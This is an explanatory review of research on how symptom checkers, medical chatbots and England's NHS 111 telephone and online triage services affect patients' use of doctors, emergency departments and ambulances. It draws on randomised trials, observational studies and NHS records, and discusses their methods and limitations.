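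| Advice | Intended to follow it, conversation | Intended to follow it, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

If people act on the intentions they reported, they will ignore most of a conversational tool's warnings, but many will stay home when it reassures them, so the emergencies it misses will cause nearly as much harm as if everyone followed its advice. The survey probably exaggerates this difference, though, because someone who has decided to call an ambulance is unlikely to stay on the page to answer it. The gap between the two versions is also uncertain, because only 31% of conversation users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey. All of the authors worked for Infermedica.

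### Chatbots with real patients

Google has also studied language models with real users, but mainly to test the quality of the models' answers. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) had 13,917 users of the Fitbit app describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and asked them two weeks later what diagnosis a clinician had given them. The study used the 1,228 reported diagnoses to check the chatbot's suggestions. If it had also asked people about their plans beforehand and their visits afterwards, it could have been a far larger version of ESSENCE for conversational AI.

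A second Google system, AMIE, was tested with patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited patients who already had an urgent appointment and whom clinic staff had judged not to need emergency care. In the five days before the appointment, 100 of them discussed their symptoms with AMIE, which suggested possible diagnoses to raise with the doctor. Another doctor watched each conversation live and corrected any errors afterwards.

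All but two of the patients kept their appointments. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts and could not legally have the planned video visit. This shows that people can talk to a chatbot and still see their doctor, but these patients had all booked a visit and agreed to use AMIE to prepare for it. The study provides no evidence about people who are still deciding whether to book.

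The study by Brodeur and colleagues provides more evidence about what happens during the visit. Doctors completed surveys after 60 of the visits, and they had read AMIE's summary before 44 of them. They found the summary helpful in 75% of those 44 cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, doctors said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing treatment. That would make AMIE a complement to care even if the number of visits stayed the same. However, the study had no comparison group of visits without AMIE, so it could not show that these changes made anyone healthier or saved any time.

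In *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) compared people who used Ash, a mental health chatbot, with people who barely used it, rather than comparing plans with actions. They surveyed people with chronic physical conditions who had signed up six months earlier. Among 169 active users, 9.5% reported two or more urgent care visits in that time, compared with 23.3% of the 73 who had barely used Ash. The two groups were about equally likely to have visited an emergency department (34.3% and 37.0%), a primary care doctor or a therapist.

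The difference in urgent care is based on 16 active users and 17 non-users. It narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers used the full range of answers instead of dividing people at two visits. Only 0.7% of invited non-users completed the survey, compared with 4.5% of invited active users, and some of the non-users were offered an extra $10. People who keep using a health app may also be people who would take their medicines and look after themselves anyway. Van Swearingen and colleagues, two of whom work for Ash's maker, acknowledge this possibility but still estimate that the difference in urgent care would be worth $56,572 a year to an employer with 1,000 staff.

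## Randomised trials with patients

The studies of Ada and of Reliant's patients could not show what people would have done without the tool. A randomised trial can, because researchers choose at random who gets the advice and then follow everyone. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in almost everything else, so a clear difference in visits is the effect of the advice. The result also depends heavily on when the advice is offered, because someone who gets it before falling ill may make more visits or fewer, while someone who has already booked an appointment can do little except keep it or cancel it.

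### Advice given before people fall ill

In *Effect of a Self-care Education Program on Medical Visits*, Vickery, Kalmer and colleagues (1983) tested self-care education at a health maintenance organisation, a kind of American insurer that also provides its members' care. Members who received the education made 17% fewer medical visits on average than the control group, and 35% fewer visits for minor illnesses. The researchers estimated that each dollar spent on the programme saved $2.50 to $3.50. They also offered a telephone information service, but members didn't use it.

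In Scotland, Heaney, Wyke and colleagues (2001), in *Assessment of impact of information booklets on use of healthcare services*, found no such effect. They posted one of two booklets about minor illness to 6,415 patients of 20 general practices and sent nothing to another 2,993. Patients' notes for the next 12 months showed no significant difference between the groups in their use of health services. Almost half of the patients had contacted an out-of-hours service in the year before the trial, so there was room for their use to fall.

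The two programmes differed in ways that could explain the results. Vickery and colleagues attributed their effect mainly to a series of written messages about deciding when to use medical care. A single booklet on treating minor illness, which arrives when the recipient is probably well, may be put away and forgotten. The content may matter too. The practices in the Scottish trial were matched in pairs, and in nine of the ten pairs, patients who received a booklet called *Health Care Manual* consulted less than those who received *What Should I Do?*. If the two booklets worked equally well, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

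Advice can also change people's intentions without changing their behaviour. Robbins, in *Minor illness education for parents of young children*, reports that parents who received the education became less inclined to consult a doctor but used services as much as other parents did. This is another reason to be wary of the Buoy study, which measured only users' plans.

*Primary care randomised controlled trial of a tailored interactive website* (Little, Stuart and colleagues, 2016) tested a website closer to a chatbot, called Internet Doctor. It asked people with coughs, colds and similar infections about their symptoms, then advised self-care, a call to the nurse-led helpline NHS Direct, or immediate medical attention. The team invited 43,769 adults from practices in southern England, and 3,044 took part. About half could use the website for 20 weeks, while the others had to wait until the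 trial ended. Participants joined whether or not they were ill, so they were generally offered the website before deciding whether to see a doctor.

Patients with access to the website reported seeing a doctor in 15.2% of their infections, compared with 18.3% in the control group. They reported contacting NHS Direct in 2.4% of infections, compared with 1.2%. For every 100 infections, the website seems to have prevented about three doctor's visits and prompted about one extra contact with NHS Direct.

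The evidence for fewer visits is weak. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have been reluctant to report a visit that the website had advised against. The practices' records showed no real difference, with a consultation for 10.3% of the people with an infection in the website group and 10.8% in the control group. These records may be incomplete, but they don't depend on participants' memories.

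The website group also had about half a day more of moderately bad symptoms per infection. That works out to three fewer visits and about 50 more days of feeling ill per 100 infections. Little and colleagues suspect that the website's advice to take ibuprofen was a cause, because the difference shrank by about a third when they adjusted for who had read the pages with that advice. They saw no sign that people were staying at home with serious illnesses. One person in the website group went into hospital within 20 weeks, compared with seven in the control group.

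### Triage of people who ask for an appointment

Patients who ring their practice and ask to see a doctor that day have already decided to seek care, so triage at that point can hardly create new patients. If anything reduces the number of contacts, this should. *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) reports the ESTEEM trial, which tested this with 20,990 patients at 42 English practices between 2011 and 2013.

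The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to GP triage, nurse triage or usual care. In the triage groups, a GP, or a nurse using decision software, rang the patient back within an hour or two and could give self-care advice or book an appointment. Over the next 28 days, patients in the GP triage group had 33% more contacts than those receiving usual care, and patients in the nurse triage group had 48% more, after adjustment for differences between practices and patients.

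| Average per patient over 28 days | Usual care | GP triage | Nurse triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Contacts without the triage call | 1.91 | about 1.72 | about 1.92 |
| Cost of triage | – | £13.01 | £6.83 |
| Cost of other GP contacts | £66.39 | £51.66 | £57.25 |
| Total cost | £75.41 | £75.21 | £75.68 |

Most of the increase comes from the triage call itself, which Campbell and colleagues counted as a contact. The second row of the table excludes these calls, estimated from the share of patients who received one. Without them, patients in the nurse-triage group had as many contacts as those in usual care, and patients in the GP-triage group had about 10% fewer. The mix of contacts changed more than the total. Face-to-face consultations with a GP fell by 39% with GP triage and by 20% with nurse triage, while telephone consultations multiplied.

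GP triage replaced some care, but the staff time it took used up the savings. In the cost rows, triage cut the cost of other GP contacts by about £15 per patient, but the calls cost £13 and patients also saw nurses a little more. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* reaches a similar conclusion about workload in practices that adopted telephone-first access.

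A large part of a chatbot's appeal to a health service is that it would not need a GP's time for each call. If software could do the work of the ESTEEM nurses at almost no cost, the total cost would fall by nearly £7 per patient, or 9%. That is doubtful, since users of NHS 111's website follow the advice they get less often than callers do. Even the nurses rarely dealt with a patient's problem by telephone alone. Only 8% of the patients they triaged had no further contact with primary care in the next 28 days, compared with 21% of those triaged by a GP.

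Campbell and colleagues found no significant increase in emergency admissions or visits to emergency departments. Eight patients died within a week of their call, five of them in the GP triage group, but independent reviewers judged that triage had not contributed to the deaths. The trial was too small to show whether triage is safe. It may also make nurse triage look better than it is, because ten practices withdrew after learning they would have to provide it, and the researchers replaced them with others from a waiting list.

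### A chatbot for patients who had booked

Chen and colleagues ran their trial of conversational AI at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-western China, between 2 June and 3 July 2025. Patients there book specialists without a family doctor to guide them, and consultations last about nine minutes. The average patient was 45, and 44% were farmers.

The researchers randomly divided 179 doctors into two groups. Patients who booked with 62 of them were never offered the chatbot. Among patients who booked online with the other 117, called the exposed doctors, the researchers randomly selected some to receive a link to the chatbot straight after booking, on average about a day before the visit. The exposed doctors saw patients with the link at 5,828 visits and patients without it at 5,838. Because both groups of patients saw the same doctors, comparing them shows the effect of offering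 the chatbot.

Two-thirds of the messages to the chatbot described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Most conversations consisted of one question and one reply. The replies covered much more than the patients had asked about. Patients mentioned a diagnostic test in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned tests in 58.2% of its replies. When it did, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. But it attached a warning to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 87.6% of mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of mentions of traditional Chinese medicine.

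Other chatbots show the same tendency. Chen and colleagues gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions. The equivalent figure for medicines varied much more, from 10% to 56%. Some of that variation comes from the scoring, which counted GPT-4o's frequent statements that "the doctor may prescribe" something as recommendations.

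What happened in the consultations matched the advice:

| Outcome | Average over all 11,666 visits | Effect of the offer, in percentage points | Effect among users, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotic | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

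The results for prescriptions and tests are statistically significant. The fall in return visits is only marginally significant, and it is not even that when the researchers account for similarities between patients of the same doctor.

Total spending did not change detectably. Bills for patients with the link included about 7 yuan less for medicines and 6 yuan more for tests, out of an average of 206 yuan. But the margin of error on the total is about 14 yuan in each direction, so the offer could have raised or lowered spending by as much as 7%.

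### From the offer to the users

Patients had a link to the chatbot for 5,828 visits but used it before only 998 of them (17%). The 4.6-point fall in prescribing is an average over all 5,828 visits, including the 4,830 before which patients did not use the chatbot. Researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of being offered a tool, whether or not one uses it.

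Only the comparison between patients who received the chatbot link and those who did not is free of self-selection, because the link was assigned at random. Patients chose whether to open it, and those who used the chatbot were younger, more often male and employed, and more likely to be on their first visit during the trial. Doctors might therefore have treated users differently from non-users even without the chatbot.

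The effect among users can still be worked out from the random offer. A fall of 4.6 points over 5,828 visits means that about 268 fewer visits ended with a prescription. If the link made no difference to patients who ignored it, then all 268 must be among the 998 visits where the patient used the chatbot, and 268 is 27% of 998. The shortcut is to divide the effect of the offer by the share who took it up:

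4.6 ÷ 0.17 = 27 percentage points

The smaller figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to send out links, because most of its patients will ignore them. The larger figure is more informative about people who do consult a chatbot, but it applies only to the kind of patient who opened the link in Sichuan. A 60-year-old farmer who starts using a chatbot next year may respond differently. Low take-up also makes the effect of an offer harder to detect, so trials of this kind need very large samples.

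There is some reason to doubt the 27-point figure, which would mean that a single question and reply cut users' prescriptions by nearly a third. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on non-users, but the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use the tool before their visit. If that message led some non-users to look up their symptoms elsewhere, and they received fewer prescriptions as a result, the effect among users is smaller than 27 points. The 4.6-point figure does not depend on this assumption.

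### How doctors and patients responded

The chatbot could change a prescription only through the doctor, and its effect varied between doctors. After the trial, the researchers asked doctors how helpful they find medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere. Among those who called it very helpful, the link reduced prescribing by about 10 percentage points and raised testing by about 9. Among the others, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed. Chen and colleagues think this suggests that doctors were going along with patients' requests, but they cannot rule out that some ordered tests to protect themselves against better-informed patients.

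The doctors did not carry the change over to other patients. Exposed doctors treated patients without the link much as the 62 doctors who never met the chatbot's users treated theirs. After the trial ended, the two groups prescribed and ordered tests similarly. However, only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' online patients had opened the link, since half had the link and 17% of those opened it. Doctors might well change their habits if nearly all their patients arrived with a chatbot's opinion.

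The doctors were not told about the experiment, but they seem to have noticed it. Exposed doctors guessed that 25% of their patients had used AI before the visit, while unexposed doctors guessed 16%. The nine-point gap is close to what one patient in twelve would produce. If the 16% is roughly right, many patients without the link were using other chatbots, and the trial measured the effect of adding one more chatbot rather than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

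In a survey after their visits, 83.3% of patients with the link were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of those without it, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90%. The difference in satisfaction could be due to chance. The difference in intentions is less likely to be, but only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with the link were less likely to answer. Doctors also perceived lower adherence among patients with the link. However, the hospital's records, which cover only part of adherence, show that these patients were just as likely to buy the medicines and complete the tests that their doctors ordered.

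Exposed doctors were slightly more likely to report that their patients described symptoms clearly and were easy to talk to, but with only 171 doctors, differences this small could be due to chance. A patient who brings better questions may please the doctor but still leave disappointed if a nine-minute consultation is too short to answer them.

It is unclear whether patients were better off. Doctors in China overprescribe antibiotics and traditional medicine, so some of the lost prescriptions were probably unnecessary. Others may have been for drugs that patients needed, but no clinician assessed which ones. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the net effect on welfare was good or bad.

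### Visits that nobody booked

The main limitation of the Sichuan trial is that patients received the link only after they had booked, so it could not measure whether a chatbot persuades people to seek care or stay at home. The results show only that a chatbot can change what a doctor does for a patient who was already coming.

Attendance is a partial exception, because a patient could still have read the chatbot's reply and stayed away. Patients missed only 6.6% of appointments overall, and the rate was similar with and without the link. This is weak evidence against substitution in general, because these patients had already chosen a doctor and paid for the appointment. Someone still deciding whether to book has much less to lose by staying at home.

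Return visits also involve a new decision to seek care. If the marginal fall of 1.2 points is real, the first visit may have gone better, or patients may have felt surer about managing on their own. Lower prescribing could also explain it, because a patient who leaves without medicine has no repeat prescription to collect. The effect did not last, and between October and December 2025 patients offered the chatbot were about as likely to visit the hospital as those not offered it. When they did visit, they were still more likely to have a test, by a marginal 1.6 points.

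Visit length also matters to a hospital with too few appointments. *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025) does not include it in any table of results, although the trial's preregistered plan listed it among the primary outcomes. The imaginary clinic receives 95 patients a day and can see 100. If every consultation became 5% shorter, the clinic could see about 105, and the mean time patients spend there would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 days. Diverting 5% of the patients instead would do no better. If prepared patients asked more questions and consultations became 3% longer, the mean time would rise to 0.48 days.

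### Chatbots that prepare the consultation

*An LLM Chatbot to Facilitate Primary-to-Specialist Care Transitions* (Tao et al., 2026) did measure consultation time. As Chen and colleagues describe the trial, a chatbot took the patient's history before a specialist visit, suggested preliminary diagnoses and ordered tests. Specialists then spent less time on each consultation, care was better coordinated, and patients were more satisfied. This kind of chatbot complements care by doing part of the doctor's work. The Sichuan chatbot gave patients advice to take to the doctor, which may be why satisfaction did not rise there.

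Google has run a larger trial of visit preparation, but it had no comparison group without AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 5,960 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit to one of three chatbots in the Google Health app. One chatbot had minimal instructions. The other two led the user through fixed steps, such as describing the problem and drawing up questions for the doctor, and differed mainly in the length of their replies. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

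In a survey straight after the conversation, 73.8% of people who had used a structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who had used a plain one. In the structured group, 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1% in the plain group. Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged the structured conversations more complete.

These figures leave out most of the 5,960 people in the trial, so they are not intention-to-treat effects like those from the Sichuan trial. Only 1,656 people started a conversation, and Tan and colleagues analysed 802 of them after excluding empty chats, chats that were not about health and some others. They kept 50% of the people who had started with a structured chatbot but only 42% of those who had started with the plain one. Randomisation had made the groups similar at the outset, but the exclusions may have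 made them less so. The survey answers cover 460 conversations, 79 of them with the plain chatbot.

Two weeks later, Tan and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen a doctor, but received answers about only 95 conversations. The question could have shown whether preparing with AI leads people to keep or drop their appointments if most of the 5,960 had answered and the trial had included a control group with no chatbot.

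## What happened when NHS 111 was introduced

Trials can follow a few thousand patients, but a tool that anyone can use may affect demand at every surgery and hospital. England has twice given its whole population a new source of medical advice. NHS 111, a free telephone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening, replaced the nurse-led line NHS Direct. It opened in pilot areas from 2010 and covered the country by 2014. An online version followed in 2017 and spread across England the next year.

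### How callers get their advice

The call handler has no clinical training and works through questions from software called NHS Pathways, which does not try to diagnose the caller. Pilbery, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, explain that the handler asks questions until reaching a symptom that the answers cannot safely rule out. That symptom determines the disposition, which is a type of service and a deadline, such as speaking to a GP within two hours. The procedure favours caution because the handler can recommend self-care only after ruling out the reasons to refer the caller to another service.

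In most other countries a clinician assesses callers from the start, according to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*. In England a clinician took part in 45% of triaged calls in the year to March 2026. Call handlers can send an ambulance or book an appointment during the call. Users of the online version answer the questions themselves. They can ask for a clinician to call them back, but they have to call 999, the emergency number, if they need an ambulance.

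The table shows where the telephone and online versions of NHS 111 send people. The telephone figures come from NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), and the online figures come from *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* (Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues, 2024).

| Advice | Telephone, year to March 2026 | Online, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
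| Ambulance | 12% | 10% |
| Emergency department | 7% | 11% |
| GP or other primary care | 43% | 43% |
| Dentist | 6% | 6% |
| Prescription | not listed | 15% |
| Self-care | 9% | 8% |
| Other | 23% | 7% |

The online and telephone emergency figures are not quite comparable, because the online figure seems to include more kinds of treatment centre. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026) gives a telephone share of 15.0% when it uses a broader category. Clinicians recommended self-care to 14.4% of the callers they assessed that month, which suggests they are more willing than the handlers to tell people to stay at home.

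People who ring 111 are already worried, and most would have sought help elsewhere without it. The service therefore does not necessarily add to demand, even though it tells fewer than one person in ten to look after themselves. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care / NHS 111 Patient Experience Survey, England* (2025) asked users what they would have done if the line had not been available. Of 33,917 responses, 27.3% named a GP, 21.1% an emergency department, 17.5% an urgent treatment centre and 12.0% an ambulance. Only 10.3% said they would have contacted nobody.

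Judging by these answers, the line appears to divert many callers from hospitals to GPs. About a fifth of callers said they would have gone to an emergency department, and 111 sends only 7% there. If callers had followed the advice, emergency visits should have fallen wherever the line opened.

### The telephone pilots

The first four areas to get NHS 111 were Durham and Darlington, Nottingham, Luton and Lincolnshire. *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2012) compared them with three similar areas without it, using monthly records from the two years before the launch and the year after. Comparing the change in the pilot areas with the change in the comparison areas removes the effect of anything that affected them all alike, such as a bad winter for flu.

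*Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013) found no significant change in visits to emergency departments or in the use of out-of-hours GPs and walk-in centres. Calls to NHS Direct fell by 19.3% (95% confidence interval 14.0% to 24.6%). Ambulance incidents, meaning cases where an ambulance was sent and arrived, rose by 2.9% (1.0% to 4.8%). The Conversation's *NHS 111 led to an increase in ambulance call outs* pointed out that this is 14,500 more incidents a year for an ambulance service that attends 500,000.

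The total number of calls to the ambulance service, including those from NHS 111, did not change significantly. A likely reason for the extra incidents is that more of the calls led to an ambulance, since 111's handlers could send one without further triage. If so, the increase resulted as much from the handlers' power to act on the advice as from the advice itself.

For every 1,000 calls that 111 triaged, NHS Direct received only 193 fewer. Some of the remaining calls to 111 were rerouted from out-of-hours GP services. Even so, total monthly activity in the emergency and urgent care system rose by between 4.7% and 12% in the pilot areas. The rise remained when the researchers assumed that 111 would eventually take over all the calls to NHS Direct and out-of-hours GPs.

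The study has two weaknesses as evidence about medical advice in general. First, Digital Health's *NHS 111 increased ambulance call-outs* noted that the comparison areas still had NHS Direct, so the researchers were comparing two advice lines with one and could not measure the effect of advice against no advice. Second, the new line was small, triaging 277,163 calls in its first year for a population of 1.8 million, or about 15 for every 100 people. In the year to March 2026 it gave about 30 dispositions for every 100 people in England. An effect on emergency departments that was too small to detect in 2011 could be twice as large now, but nobody can repeat the comparison because every area has the line.

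Turner and colleagues estimated that the pilots cost the NHS an extra £307,000 a month, or about £13 per triaged call. The estimate ranged from a saving of £118,000 to a cost of £733,000, with a 21% chance of a saving. They also estimated that 111 would save the NHS £2.5 million a month if it replaced NHS Direct nationally and handled all the calls to out-of-hours GPs, with a range from a saving of £12 million to a cost of £7 million. The two estimates differ largely because the second assumes that 111 replaces an older service instead of running alongside it.

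### The online version

NHS England hoped the website would reduce demand on the telephone line. Turner, Knowles and Simpson (2021) tested this in *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*. They studied 18 areas, each with at least two years of data from before the website was introduced there and one year from after.

People took up the website gradually, so Turner and colleagues did more than check whether calls changed on the launch date. They used what they call a dose–response model, in which the dose is the number of online contacts in an area each month. The model estimates whether calls were higher or lower in months with more online contacts, after allowing for the long-term trend, the season and any sudden change at the launch. They then averaged the results over the 18 areas.

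| Monthly outcome | Change per 1,000 online contacts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged telephone calls | +1.3% | −0.4% to +2.9% |
| Advice to use an ambulance, telephone and online | +6.7% | +3.5% to +10.0% |
| Advice to go to an emergency department, telephone and online | +5.0% | +1.0% to +9.2% |
| Advice to contact primary care, telephone and online | +5.1% | +2.7% to +7.6% |
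| Advice that no service was needed, telephone and online | +3.4% | +0.2% to +6.7% |

The first row suggests that the website did not replace telephone calls on average, although calls fell in four of the areas. Each of the other rows adds the online dispositions to the telephone ones, so these rows are much weaker evidence than they seem that the website created demand for ambulances and hospitals.

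In a hypothetical area, 111 takes 10,000 calls a month and sends an ambulance to 12% of callers, or 1,200 people. The website then opens, and 1,000 people use it in a month. It advises 100 of them to call 999. If none of the 1,000 would have rung 111, ambulance recommendations rise by 8%, from 1,200 to 1,300, even if all 100 were about to dial 999 anyway. If all 1,000 would have rung 111, the telephone line now takes 9,000 calls and sends 1,080 ambulances. With the 100 online recommendations, the total is 1,180, a fall of 2%.

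So because the website did not replace calls, the combined totals were almost bound to rise. The last row of the table supports this reading. Recommendations to use no service rose by 3.4%, not far behind the rest, and the confidence intervals overlap. If the website were pushing people towards care, these recommendations should have fallen as a share of the total, or at least grown much more slowly.

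Some of the increases also depended on how the researchers modelled the trend. When they fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the rise in emergency department recommendations became a fall, and the rise for primary care was no longer statistically significant. The ambulance result was less sensitive to this choice. The website spread too quickly for the study to have comparison areas, so other changes in the same months could have affected any of these figures.

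Turner and colleagues say they counted advice rather than visits. To learn what people did, they surveyed 3,728 online users and 795 callers. Within seven days, 31% of the online users had contacted no health service, compared with 16% of the callers. Online users were also less likely to have contacted emergency services, and 67.5% said they had fully followed the advice, compared with 88% of callers. If about a third of online users contact no service, the increase in visits must be much smaller than the increase in recommendations, and visits could even have fallen.

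The website's users may have stayed at home because of their age rather than because of the website, since young adults recover from many illnesses without help. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 61% of online users in 2019 were aged 16 to 34, and 1% were 75 or over. *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111* (Simpson, Jacques and colleagues, 2022) gives the equivalent figures for callers in 2016 as 31% and 14%. Yet among people advised to use an ambulance, an emergency department or primary care, 14.8% of online users were told to call an ambulance, compared with 12.8% of callers, which is odd for a younger group. Either the young people who went online were unusually ill, or the questions lead to more cautious advice when no one is there to interpret the answers.

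### How many calls must move online

A website saves the NHS money only when people use it instead of ringing. If most of its users would not have rung, the NHS pays for the website as well as the calls. Turner and colleagues calculated that running the website alongside the telephone line would cost more each year than the telephone line alone unless at least 38% of calls moved online.

The latest figures suggest that this has not happened. NHS Pathways (2026) counted 792,004 completed online sessions and 1,769,248 triaged calls to 111 in May 2026. If every online user would otherwise have rung, there would have been about 2.56 million calls without the website, and it would have replaced 31% of them. That is the highest possible share, and it is below the 38% threshold. The true share is probably much lower, since 35% of the online users in Turner's survey said they did not want to use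 the telephone service. However, the costs behind the threshold have probably changed since 2021, and a cheaper website would need to replace fewer calls.

The calculation also leaves out any benefit to the health of the website's users. Someone who would never have phoned may learn from the website that their chest pain needs an ambulance, which adds to the NHS's costs but may save their life.

### What people did with the advice

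Hospital records show more reliably than surveys whether callers followed the advice. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017 to visits to major emergency departments in the next 48 hours. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, checked whether London callers' next recorded contact with any urgent care service matched the advice.

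| Advice | Yorkshire: went to an emergency department | London: next contact matched the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 69.7% | 67% |
| Emergency department | 68.6% | 43% |
| Primary care | 8.5% | 35% |
| Self-care | 18.2% | 81% |

People in the London data appear much more likely to follow advice to stay at home than advice to seek care, which matches what users of Infermedica's symptom checker said they intended to do, but gaps in the records would produce the same pattern. The data covered GPs only outside normal hours, so a caller who was told to see a GP and saw their own the next morning appears to have ignored the advice. Someone told to look after themselves counts as having done so if no visit is recorded, even if they made one. The advice was also missing for two-thirds of the cases.

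The Yorkshire figures are flawed in a different way, because the self-care group includes people who ended the call without getting a recommendation. Those in the group who went to hospital typically arrived about an hour after ringing, so many of them may have given up on the call and set off. Some callers assigned an ambulance stayed at home because the paramedics decided they did not need hospital, so staying at home was not a failure to follow advice.

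Pilbery and colleagues studied 56,102 calls to 111 in 2021 from patients of Bradford GPs who were advised to use primary care, using records that covered GP contacts at all hours. After 47.6% of the calls, the patient's next contact was with primary care, while after 38.8% the patient had no recorded contact with any service for 72 hours. A shortage of GP care explains part of this. Among patients who were meant to have contact with a GP within an hour, and whose first contact was with a GP, only 37% had it in time. Among the roughly 6,000 patients for whom 111 booked an appointment, 59% had no recorded contact within 72 hours, compared with 36% of those without a booking. England was in lockdown for part of that year, and patients with bookings may have had milder problems. Booking links seem to have turned advice into visits for the Portuguese users of Ada, but this result suggests they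 may not always do so.

Some callers needed hospital care even though 111 had directed them to primary care or self-care. In Yorkshire, 289,748 people went to an emergency department after receiving such advice, and hospitals admitted 106,207 of them. The people admitted were 3.8% of everyone who received such advice. Lewis and colleagues treat these admissions as cases that 111 probably misjudged, but a few patients will have got worse after the call, and others followed the advice and saw a GP, who sent them to hospital. In Bradford, about 9% of the patients who had contact with primary care went to an emergency department next.

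Of the Yorkshire callers, 21.5% were in an emergency department within two days, close to the 21.1% of people in NHS England's survey who said they would have gone to one if 111 had not existed. Some of the 12% who said they would have called an ambulance would have ended up there too, so the line may still divert a few callers in every hundred. The comparison is rough because the two groups lived in different places and used the line years apart. Even so, counting actual visits removes most of the large diversion suggested by the 7% of callers who are told to go to an emergency department, which fits the lack of change in the pilots.

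### "Avoidable" visits

Researchers who study 111 often report how many of these visits were avoidable. They call a visit to a major emergency department avoidable (or "non-urgent") if the patient received no investigation, treatment or referral that required the department's facilities. Lewis and colleagues classed 10.0% of the visits as avoidable. The share was 5.2% for people who arrived after 111 had sent an ambulance and 16.5% for those told to make their own way. In Bradford, 11.1% of the visits were avoidable.

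The definition of an avoidable visit can err in both directions, so these low figures do not mean that nine visits in ten were needed. If a doctor orders a heart tracing and a blood test out of caution for a man with reflux, his visit counts as unavoidable because he used the department's facilities, even if his symptoms made a heart attack very unlikely. A visit counts as avoidable if the doctor only looked at the patient and sent them home, even though coming in may have been a sensible precaution. The definition works better for comparing two groups of patients at the same hospitals than for measuring how much care is wasted.

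### Callers who hung up

All of these studies describe people who received advice. In 2022, when the line was badly overloaded, nearly 18% of callers hung up before anyone spoke to them. Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, used such callers to approximate a comparison with people who received no advice. They followed 19,056 callers in Bradford who had hung up and 168,609 whom NHS 111 had triaged, between January 2022 and June 2023.

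| Within 72 hours of the call | Hung up | Triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Went to an emergency department | 7.2% | 21% |
| Made a visit that was not avoidable | 5.8% | 18% |
| Median time to a visit that was not avoidable | 10 hours | 8 hours |

After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and the time of the call, people who hung up were about a third as likely as triaged callers, in any given hour, to make an emergency visit that was not avoidable (hazard ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.34). If triage caused the whole difference, NHS 111 would add a great deal to demand, prompting about 14 emergency visits for every 100 callers, 12 of them for problems that needed the emergency department.

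That is hard to believe, because people who hang up are likely to be less ill than those who wait. The researchers could not adjust for this, since nobody had asked the people who hung up about their symptoms. Some of them will have used 111 Online or gone to a GP. The researchers could identify callers who hung up only if they had a triaged call in the previous year or the following month, which left out about a fifth of them. Pilbery and colleagues say their results show an association and not a cause.

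The pilots provide a rough check. If triage added 14 emergency visits per 100 calls, the 277,163 calls in the pilot areas would have led to about 38,000 extra visits in a year, or 21 for every 1,000 residents. The study would probably have detected a rise that large, but it found no significant change. Some of the pilots' callers could have used NHS Direct instead, which weakens the check a little. Even so, most of the gap in Bradford is probably due to differences between callers who hung up and those who stayed on the line. Part of the gap may still be an effect of triage, and even a two-hour delay can matter for someone with a serious illness. It would be better to compare callers who faced queues of different lengths, because queue length varies for reasons unrelated to how ill a particular caller is. That would be harder now that the line has improved, with only 3% of callers giving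 up in the year to March 2026.

### What carries over to conversational AI

People add a new source of advice to the ones they already use, and this is the finding most likely to apply to chatbots. Calls to NHS Direct fell by much less than the number of calls 111 took, and the website did not detectably reduce calls to 111. In Turnbull's survey, people who had used 111 Online were more likely than others to have also used the telephone line and other urgent care services. A rise in health questions to ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that people are asking doctors fewer questions.

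The low share of self-care advice is much less likely to carry over to chatbots. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* cites several studies that found triage by non-clinicians too risk-averse. That caution comes from fixed rules and from a public service's duty of care to everyone who calls. Chatbots do not follow a fixed set of questions, and the models tested on written cases differed widely in how readily they recommended care.

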